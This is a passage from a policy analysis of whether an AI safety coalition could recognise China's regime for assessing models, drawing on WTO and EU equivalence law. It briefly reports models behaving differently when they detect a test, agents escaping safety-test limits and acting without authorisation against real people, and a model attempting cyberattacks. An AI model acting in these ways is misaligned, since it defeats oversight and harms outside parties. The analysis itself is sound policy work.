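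### Why the results do not measure the filing

No published comparison isolates the effect of the filing. Ideally, a researcher would test the same model before and after the company prepared it for the CAC, with the same questions in the same language. Failing that, the researcher could compare filed models with similar unfiled ones. The available studies compare Chinese models with US models, which differ in applicable law but also in training data, budgets, safety training and release methods.

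Comparing models released before and after GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025 does not reveal much about the standard's effect either. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, resisted jailbreaks much better than DeepSeek's earlier R1-0528, but the models come from different companies and CAISI tested them with different sets of requests. Kimi K3 also came out after the standard took effect, and its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks.

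A Chinese delegation could not claim that its assessment ensures good performance on frontier safety tests, because several leading models from companies subject to the assessment performed poorly. The models might have performed even worse without it, but none of these studies tests that.

The testers' national interests also deserve some weight. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees the agency, called them a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". Presenting the work this way gives CAISI some reason to choose tests on which Chinese models look bad.

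Several things limit this problem. CAISI has reported results that favour a Chinese model, finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check that it had set the models up correctly. Most usefully, the weights and many of the benchmarks are public, so a Chinese laboratory could repeat much of the work and publish its own figures if they differed. It could not repeat the tests that use private benchmarks, which include those on safeguards.

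### What outsiders can check

A member that wanted to verify China's compliance could learn some things today without asking Beijing for anything.

| What a member might want to know | Whether it can find out |
|---|---|
| Whether a service has completed its filing | Yes, from the CAC's public list |
| Which version of the model officials tested | Not reliably |
| The scores in the company's self-assessment | No, unless the company publishes them |
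| What official testers asked and found | No |
| How many services the authorities turned away | No |
| What a published open-weight model can do | Yes, by testing a downloaded copy |
| What an unreleased or closed model can do | Only with the developer's help |

The CAC publishes accepted filings without scores, so a reader cannot tell whether a service scored 91% or 99%. A tester in Chongqing could not simply send a report to a coalition's secretariat, because of the confidentiality duty in Article 19 of the Interim Measures.

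Other Chinese laws add to the difficulty. The Data Security Law, in force since 2021, forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, though a coalition's technical office would probably not count as either. Companies may also need to pass a separate CAC assessment before sending "important data" abroad, and regulators could decide that this includes results about attacks on infrastructure. The State Secrets Law, as revised in 2024, requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not formally state secrets but could cause harm if leaked.

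Sharing is still possible under these laws, because the government can approve disclosures and a company can publish its own results, as Z.ai did. But a foreign government would depend on Beijing's permission and could not count on getting it each time. A coalition that wanted verifiable results would therefore need China to agree in advance on what its companies and officials could share.

China already publishes some test results through a route separate from the CAC filing. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes how the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July 2026, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. Participation is voluntary, so companies that expect to do badly can stay away, but the scheme shows that Chinese institutions do not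 treat every safety result as secret.

#### Testing the weights directly

Open weights give outsiders their best chance to test Chinese models. UK and US testers did not need China's consent to examine GLM-5.2, and they could have retrained it or removed its refusals. Outsiders can therefore test a model with published weights more thoroughly than a Chinese official with a test account can.

Testers who have to wait for the weights get them when everybody else does, so if a test shows that a model gives serious help with an attack, it is too late to stop the release. The joint test of Kimi K3 was an exception. The institutes published it on 23 July, and Moonshot was due to release the weights by 27 July, which gave other governments at most four days to react. No law required Moonshot to respond to the findings.

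UK AISI said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as the other two models once it had the weights. The posts AISI had listed by late October include no such test. Outside testing depends on whether a foreign institute has the time and money to do it, so a coalition could not substitute it for a duty on the developer.

China is not one of the ten members of the international network of government testers, so it has not taken part in the network's joint exercises as a member. According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), China has put its diplomatic effort into the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which others see as a rival to US-led efforts.

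Chinese officials could also reasonably ask whether foreign laboratories are secure enough to test their companies' models. Agents have escaped the limits of safety tests in several countries, including during a test at AISI in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A testing agreement would have to cover the laboratory's security as well as access to the model.

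### The US–China dialogue

Talks between the United States and China are the most promising route to shared testing. Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. At that meeting, US officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent described the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency", according to War on the Rocks (2026).

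At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The Chinese statement was a single page, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called it light on details. China referred to an AI dialogue, while the White House referred to one on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

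An incident channel would let the two governments communicate after something had gone wrong, but unlike a testing arrangement, it would not show either government what a new model could do. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, for example, Washington could use the channel to assure Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, pointed out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the channel's value would depend on what counted as an incident and who answered at each end.

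Bessent went further on 10 November, saying the two sides expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". For a coalition, this is the most relevant statement in the dialogue because it concerns how and when models are tested. An exchange could show Chinese officials how US testers try to draw out a model's full abilities, and give US officials their first reliable account of what the CAC's testers do. Neither side would have to adopt the other's methods or hand over results.

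Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese readout included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but the United States had not yet published its own when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the fuller quotation in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

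Neither of those reports mentions an agreement on testing models before release. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, but the other accounts do not confirm this. The leaders' public positions differed, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi calling for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The exchange Bessent expected may still happen, but there is no public evidence that it has.

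War on the Rocks had noted after the September summit that the dialogue and the channel lacked any means of enforcement or verification, and compared them to the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War. Such measures can lead to further ones. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 led to risk reduction centres in both capitals, but not until 1987.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in December, according to *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026), an interview published by the National Committee on United States–China Relations. A coalition would benefit if they agreed in writing to compare how each side tests the same open-weight model. GLM-5.2 would be convenient because both governments can already download it and neither would have to reveal secrets about the model.

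## How a coalition could classify regimes with different risk priorities

China does not require developers to test frontier models for the most severe hazards, and other governments cannot check most of the tests it does require. A coalition that accepted both findings would still have to decide how to respond to China's application. It could refuse the application or use one of several alternatives that international bodies have developed for judging foreign rules.

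| Classification | Rule | China's status today | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rules | The applicant's law must match the coalition's text | Refused | A secretariat that compares the texts |
| Equivalence of result | Different rules count if they give the same protection | Refused until it tests for severe hazards | A technical panel, with a right of appeal |
| Recognition part by part | The coalition judges each part of the regime separately | Power to hold back public services recognised; hazard tests and disclosure still missing | A panel on each part, then a vote of members on admission |
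| Provisional status | The applicant joins with limited rights and a date for closing named gaps | Provisional member | Members vote, and a panel checks progress at the deadline |
| Separate agreement | The two sides cooperate on chosen subjects without membership | Partner outside the coalition | Negotiators for both sides |

How a coalition classifies a regime matters more if membership brings material benefits. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that the G7 discussed "trusted partner" access to US models in June 2026. If coalition members got such access, admitting a state with weak testing could be dangerous, and refusing a state with good testing would deny it a major benefit.

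### Identical rules

If the coalition adopted the safety chapter of the EU Code and refused any applicant whose law did not match its text, China would fail. Its standard lists 31 content and service risks, while the Code names four severe hazards. This method would leave little room for favouritism, since members could not admit a friendly state with the same gaps.

However, a strict comparison penalises harmless differences. It would count China's official control over launches as a mismatch, although that control is stricter than the Code's rules. The United States would fail too, because it has no federal duty to test, and members would have to amend their laws whenever testers improved their methods.

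### Equivalence of result

A coalition could avoid these problems by using equivalence, which means judging a regime by what it achieves. The World Trade Organization (WTO) applies equivalence to food safety, and the European Union applies it to personal data.

#### The WTO's rule on food safety

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from disease, pests and contaminated food. Suppose one country controls salmonella by treating chicken carcasses and another by vaccinating hens. Under Article 4, the importing country must accept the other's method if the exporting country "objectively demonstrates" that it reaches the importer's chosen level of protection. The exporter must also, on request, give the importer reasonable access for inspection and testing.

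Under a committee decision from 2001, revised in 2004 and reprinted in a WTO collection (2021), the importer should also identify the risks its measure addresses, state the level of protection it wants, and supply a risk assessment or technical justification. It should normally respond to a request within six months. The committee added that equivalence does not require "duplication or sameness of measures".

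A coalition that followed this approach would first have to state how much help with a biological weapon was too much. China would then have to show that its system kept models below that level. A 95% score on questions about discrimination and separatism would not show this.

The WTO's experience is discouraging for applicants. In *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, Delev and Greaves Siew (2024) counted only 36 decisions recognising equivalence since 1995. They argue that the WTO's sanitary and phytosanitary agreement in effect gives importers a conditional right to refuse, because the exporter must prove its case and the importer judges the evidence. They also argue that regulators need to trust one another before recognition can become common.

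Lawyers also disagree about what happens when an importer's own measures fall short of the level it demands from others. On one reading, the exporter must still reach the stated level. Delev and Greaves Siew find the other reading more persuasive, that the exporter need only match what the importer's own measures achieve, and the committee's decision supports them. A coalition would soon face this question, because if the United States demanded weapons tests, China could reply that US law does not require them either. Members could settle the question in advance by setting one level and applying it to the founders too.

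WTO case law provides little guidance. A dispute over US restrictions on Chinese poultry might have clarified Article 4's rule on equivalence, but neither the parties nor the panel discussed the issue, according to the legal scholar Regan (2012).

#### The EU's test for data protection

The EU restricts transfers of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. Once the European Commission finds a country's protection adequate, companies can send data there without further safeguards, according to the Commission's *Adequacy decisions*.

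The EU's Court of Justice defined "adequate" in *Schrems* (2015). A foreign country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's but need not be identical. The country may use different means as long as they prove effective in practice. The Court used the same test in an opinion on passenger data sent to Canada, quoted in the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Case law digest* (2021). A later judgment, reproduced by GUARDINT, carried the test over to the EU's current privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

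The *Schrems* case concerned safe harbour, a scheme under which US companies certified that they followed a set of privacy principles. The Court accepted self-certification in principle, but said that its reliability depended on effective ways of detecting and punishing violations. The principles did not bind US public authorities, and companies had to disregard them when they conflicted with national security requirements. The Commission had also never established that US law ensured adequate protection. The Court therefore declared the Commission's recognition of the scheme invalid, 15 years after it was granted.

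Under this approach, China's reliance on company self-assessments would not rule out equivalence. Members would need to know whether official testers catch bad assessments, which outsiders cannot currently find out. They would also need to know whether Chinese secrecy law could override a promise to share results, as national security overrode the safe harbour principles. But even a perfectly supervised content review would fail, because it protects people from different hazards than the coalition's tests do.

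The CJEU also requires the Commission to recheck its findings periodically, and whenever evidence raises doubts about them. The GDPR's *Chapter V Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations* requires a review at least every four years. That interval would be far too long for AI, since ChatGPT is only about four years old.

#### Where the comparisons fail for AI

China and the coalition could disagree about the evidence from AI tests even if both acted in good faith, because testers have no agreed unit for "help with a weapon" and some models perform differently when they detect a test. Food regulators have less of this problem because they can often measure the hazard directly, for example by counting bacteria in a sample, and an inspection does not change how bacteria behave.

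An importing country can also protect its citizens from a shipment of chicken by turning it away. But refusing to recognise China's testing would not keep a Chinese open-weight model out of other countries, because a criminal in a member state could still download it.

The comparison with data protection fails because the danger runs in the opposite direction. The EU controls the data it wants to protect, so it can protect its residents by stopping their data from leaving. With AI, the danger comes from a model built elsewhere, and excluding the model's home country from the coalition does not reduce that danger. Exclusion could even increase the danger if that country's government stopped sharing information about incidents.

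The Commission also compares foreign law with a detailed body of EU law, and an EU court can overturn its decisions. A new coalition would have neither a body of law nor a court unless its members created them. People whose privacy a country violates can also complain while the damage is still small, as Maximillian Schrems did, but the first sign that a country had inadequately tested AI models for weapons risks might be an attack.

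These differences weaken the case for granting equivalence on documentary evidence, though equivalence can still be useful. The biggest objection to equivalence is that members could use it to refuse any country they disliked, since evidence about AI capabilities will nearly always leave some room for doubt. A panel with published criteria and a right of appeal would limit such refusals. If each member decided for itself, as importing countries do under WTO rules, some might accept China's regime as equivalent while others rejected it.

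### Recognition part by part

A coalition can judge the parts of a regime separately. The WTO committee's decision allows a country to recognise one measure without recognising the entire system. Under the GDPR, the European Commission can limit an adequacy finding to a territory or to specified sectors. According to the Commission, the United Kingdom's adequacy decision is the only one that covers data exchanges between law enforcement authorities.

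The part of China's regime most worth recognising is the authorities' legal power to hold back a service before release. The coalition could accept this power as meeting its requirement for official control over releases. It would then ask China to add tests for weapons development, cyberattack and loss of control, and to share the results. Partial recognition fits the evidence better than outright acceptance or refusal, because China's regime has strong consequences for failing an assessment but weak coverage of these hazards and weak disclosure.

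One fair objection is that the parts of a regime depend on one another. A gate improves safety only to the extent that the test for passing it does. If officials hold back models because of their political answers but have no findings on pathogens, a coalition that recognises the gate is giving credit for something that has not yet protected anyone from a pathogen. The WTO committee accepted a milder version of this point when it said that countries might also need to evaluate the infrastructure around a measure.

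Given this objection, recognition of the gate should not lead to full membership or its benefits. The gate is still useful, because a government that already has one can add a new test without first creating the power to enforce it. China could also advertise partial recognition as a general pass. To discourage this, the coalition should list the missing parts alongside the recognised one when it publishes its decision.

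### Provisional status with a deadline

Provisional status lets an applicant take part while it closes named gaps. Governments that want to join the WTO can become observers, initially for five years. They describe their trade policies and any planned reforms. They can attend meetings and can usually speak, but they can't make proposals without an invitation or take part in decisions. An observer that has not opened accession negotiations after five years can ask for an extension but must submit an updated description of its policies.

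A coalition could treat China similarly. China would attend technical meetings and join exercises on harmless test questions, but it would not vote or receive sensitive material. It might have 18 months to add severe-hazard tests to the filing and agree on how to share results. The food safety agreement gave developing countries two years to apply most of its rules where they lacked expertise or resources, and it gave the least-developed countries five years. China has less need for such a long delay because a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai has already written a framework for such tests and run some of them.

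The main danger is that the coalition lets the deadline pass without acting. Members may find it awkward to remove a major power, and the WTO's option to extend observer status shows how a temporary arrangement can continue. The coalition could reduce this danger by making the status lapse automatically unless members vote to renew it. China's opponents would then not need a majority to remove it. Capabilities may also advance a long way before the deadline.

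### A separate agreement outside membership

China and the coalition could also cooperate without deciding on membership. They might agree to report serious incidents, compare tests of the same open-weight model, or warn each other about newly discovered ways to remove safeguards. The US–China dialogue already covers some of these topics.

This option suits governments that distrust each other, because they can start with a narrow subject and stop if it goes badly. It may also be the only option Beijing would accept. China has its own organisation for AI cooperation, whose founding members do not include the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan or South Korea, according to KBC's *China positions itself as a leader in global AI governance* (2026).

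But a separate agreement would oblige China to test only if the text said so, and China would have little reason to accept that duty without the benefits of membership. Other states with weak testing might ask for the same deal, and the coalition's condition would then bind only states already willing to meet it.

### Whether all risk priorities deserve equal standing

China could object to such a classification by arguing that every state tests for the risks that worry it most. A country with a history of ethnic violence may worry most about hate speech, and one where many hospitals use AI may worry about medical errors. China could then argue that, because no neutral authority can rank these concerns, a coalition should give equal standing to every serious testing regime, including one that puts political stability first.

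Parts of this argument have wide support. The Bletchley signatories accepted that countries might classify risks based on their own circumstances. Xi Jinping included "respecting cultural diversity" among the four principles for AI cooperation he presented in July 2026, according to KBC. Chinese and American outlooks also differ. The Singaporean news outlet CNA reported in September 2026 that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, while debate in the United States focuses on whether it could threaten humanity.

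#### Two invented states

In a hypothetical democracy called Estmark, a lending algorithm once turned away thousands of people from a minority group. The law now requires independent auditors to test every public AI model for bias, and Estmark does no other testing. The auditors publish their results, and the government can block a model that fails.

Its neighbour Solvia tests only for child safety. Its testers pose as children and try to get models to produce sexual content, encourage self-harm or explain how to hide things from parents. They are skilled and persistent, and Solvia has stopped several releases on their advice.

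Both regimes deserve respect, and the bias tests may well be better than anyone else's. But a model could pass every test in Estmark and then help somebody in Solvia make a pathogen. If the coalition accepted either country's tests as frontier safety testing, its members would learn nothing about that danger.

The argument that all states' risk priorities deserve equal standing is too broad. Under it, a coalition would have to accept a state that worried only about insults to its president and tested for nothing else. A state that saw no risks and did no testing could also claim equal treatment.

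The argument wrongly treats a state's right to set priorities at home as a claim on other states. Estmark is entitled to spend its whole testing budget on bias, but its neighbours can still object that this does not answer their question about pathogens. That objection does not require ranking bias below weapons, just as a fire inspector can value hygiene and still refuse an excellent hygiene certificate as proof of fire safety.

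#### Hazards that cross borders

A coalition needs a reason for requiring tests for some hazards and not others, or its list will reflect only its founders' fears. The best available reason is that some hazards cross borders. A coalition may insist on tests for a hazard if a model released or used in one state could cause severe harm in another, and the second state could not reliably prevent that harm with its own rules.

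The WTO's food safety agreement similarly covers measures meant to protect life or health within the territory of the member that adopts them. An importing country can ask about salmonella in another country's chicken because its own people will eat the chicken, so it cannot ask on those grounds about chicken that is never exported.

| Hazard | Can severe harm cross a border? | Can the affected state protect itself with its own rules? | Admitted? |
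|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes, because disease spreads | No | Yes |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes, because an attacker can use a foreign model | Only partly | Yes |
| Large-scale cyberattack | Yes | Only partly | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes, if the system can reach outside networks | Only partly | Yes |
| Manipulation | Sometimes | Partly, by regulating services | Only covert campaigns aimed at another country |
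| Bias | Sometimes, through exported products | Yes, by testing products where people use them | No |
| Harm to children | Sometimes | Mostly | Perhaps AI-generated abuse imagery |
| Prohibited political content | Sometimes | Largely, by blocking services | No |

Chemical weapons fit the principle less obviously than biological weapons do, because a nerve agent usually harms people near where it is released. The principle still covers them, because the model that helped the attacker may have come from another country.

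Solvia also benefits from the principle. Images of child abuse made with a model in one country can spread to any other, and a state that bans them at home cannot stop people abroad from producing them. Members might add this hazard to the list or leave it to criminal law and police cooperation. Either way, Solvia would still have to test for the other hazards.

Political content is the hardest case. Beijing could say that foreign chatbots spread separatist ideas among its citizens and that it considers the breakup of the country a severe harm. If a government's own view of severity were enough, any member could use the principle to demand censorship in all the others. The coalition therefore has to define severe harm in advance, for example as mass casualties or the prolonged failure of essential services. China can also already protect itself by blocking foreign AI services that break its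 rules, which no country can do with an epidemic.

The definition reflects a value judgement that China shares at least in part. China's AI safety framework discusses weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In September 2026, the state newspaper *China Daily* came very close to the cross-border principle when it wrote that China and the United States should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*).

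The principle also affects which models a state must test. It covers models that a company offers only to customers abroad, which Chinese rules exempt. The effects of losing control of a model could cross a border before its release, so the principle also covers powerful models that developers use internally. Both points apply equally to US and European developers.

### The objection that recognition would endorse censorship

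Some members would oppose any recognition because the Chinese assessment suppresses political speech. They could argue that a coalition of mostly democratic states would be endorsing a censor, and that other governments would copy the Chinese approach.

The coalition could partly address this problem by recognising China's regime part by part. It would recognise officials' power to stop a release, but would not approve their past reasons for using it. The EU does something similar when it accepts a country's protection of commercial data without making a finding about data held by that country's police. The coalition could also state that political restrictions earn no credit, and require China to report results on severe hazards separately from results on content.

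This only partly answers the objection, because the same agency would run both kinds of test and outsiders could not tell why it had held back a particular service. Technical cooperation would also risk strengthening censorship, since a developer can use the same methods to make a model's refusals harder to bypass whether the questions are about nerve agents or Tiananmen Square. Members would be wise to share tests of dangerous capability more freely than techniques for strengthening refusals.

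Some governments may find these drawbacks unacceptable. They could add a human rights condition to the coalition's terms and apply it to every applicant. That would be more honest than using a safety condition to refuse China over its censorship, and Beijing would know that better testing for weapons risks would not be enough for admission.

### The objection that the terms exclude China

Chinese state media have made the opposite complaint. In September 2026, after Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed slowing frontier AI development and the heads of two rival companies endorsed the idea, *China Daily* compared their plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". It added that a global safety framework without China would not be quite global. Another state-backed newspaper, the *Global Times*, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook",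 according to Chen in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*.

Both newspapers were attacking a plan by companies, but they would probably make the same criticism of a coalition of states. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) described the participants in Pax Silica, the US-led supply chain initiative, as building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security.

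The suspicion has some basis. Amodei's essay also urged tighter controls on chip exports to China. The Pax Silica declaration does not name China, but Tseng's (2026) *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* reports that on the day members signed it, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced US chips through data centres in third countries. The report appeared in The Epoch Times, which is strongly critical of the Chinese government. Countries outside the rivalry worry as well. The Indian Express' *In China's creation of new global AI body* noted a growing concern that safety could become a pretext for denying access to technology, and that states had used environmental and child labour standards in this way.

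Distrust could also make testing harder. According to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Chinese AI researchers have closer contact with their American colleagues than anyone else in China, but are starting to conclude that the American AI community is motivated only by anti-Chinese ideology. A coalition would need these researchers' help to run tests in Chinese laboratories.

Taken literally, however, the complaint about the club describes good practice. If members know who is applying when they write the terms, they can tailor them to keep that applicant out, which is harder when the terms are published in advance. Whether the terms are fair depends on whether they have a reason unrelated to the applicant's identity, whether the applicant could meet them, and whether the founders must meet them too.

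The hazard list passes on the first point, because it would exclude democratic Estmark for the same reason as China. China could also meet the terms by adding tests that its own researchers already know how to run. The weak point is the treatment of the founders, because *China Daily* would be largely right if the coalition admitted the United States without a legal duty to test and refused China for gaps in its tests. The WTO agreement forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between members with similar conditions, including in favour of a member's own territory. A coalition should adopt an equivalent rule.

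Procedural rules can also help. Under the *UK-Australia Free Trade Agreement*, a country that refuses to recognise the other's regional pest and disease conditions must explain why within a reasonable time. If an incident leads it to withdraw recognition, the two must work together to see whether they can restore it. An applicant that receives written reasons for a refusal can fix the problem or show that the reasons are a pretext. Consulting China on the draft terms would help even more, though its officials might decline to take part.

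### A sample clause

A clause for part-by-part recognition could read:

A coalition could judge each part of an applicant's regime separately, so that recognition of one part would not imply approval of any other. Only states that met three requirements would become full members, and founding members would have to meet the same terms. First, a public authority must be able, by law or settled practice, to stop a developer from offering a frontier model to the public, or publishing its weights, until the developer has completed an official assessment. Second, the applicant's law must require tests of whether each frontier model could substantially help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon or a large-scale cyberattack, or could escape its operators' control. Testers must try to get past the model's refusals, and tests for loss of control must also cover models that a developer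 uses only internally. The authority must stop a release if a result exceeds limits set in an annex to the coalition's terms. Third, the applicant must give the coalition's technical panel the methods and results, and reasonable access to repeat the tests, while the panel must protect hazardous details. Restrictions on political expression would earn no credit. The panel would decide on each requirement within six months and give written reasons. Its findings would last for one year, or less if new evidence raised doubt.

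China would meet paragraph 2 for chatbots and other public services, but only because the clause accepts "settled practice" as well as law. It would not do so for a developer that publishes model weights without running a service.

China's regime would fail paragraph 3, because the content review neither covers the named hazards nor requires testers to get past refusals. The draft mandatory standard for AI agents might later satisfy part of the requirement on loss of control. China would also fail paragraph 4 until it agreed to share its methods and results and let the panel repeat the tests. Under paragraph 5, the panel would disregard the model's score on political questions, whether high or low.

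The panel would therefore recognise China's control over the release of public services but refuse it full membership. Its written decision would list the changes China would need to make: add tests for severe hazards to the filing for frontier models, extend the pre-release assessment to published weights, test powerful internal models for loss of control, and agree to share results. Members could offer China provisional status while it made these changes.

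The coalition would give Estmark nearly the same answer, recognizing its power to block models and asking for tests beyond bias. The United States would do worse on paragraph 2, because no federal law lets an authority hold back a frontier model until its developer has completed an assessment. American developers run many of the tests in paragraph 3, but those tests would not count until the law required them.
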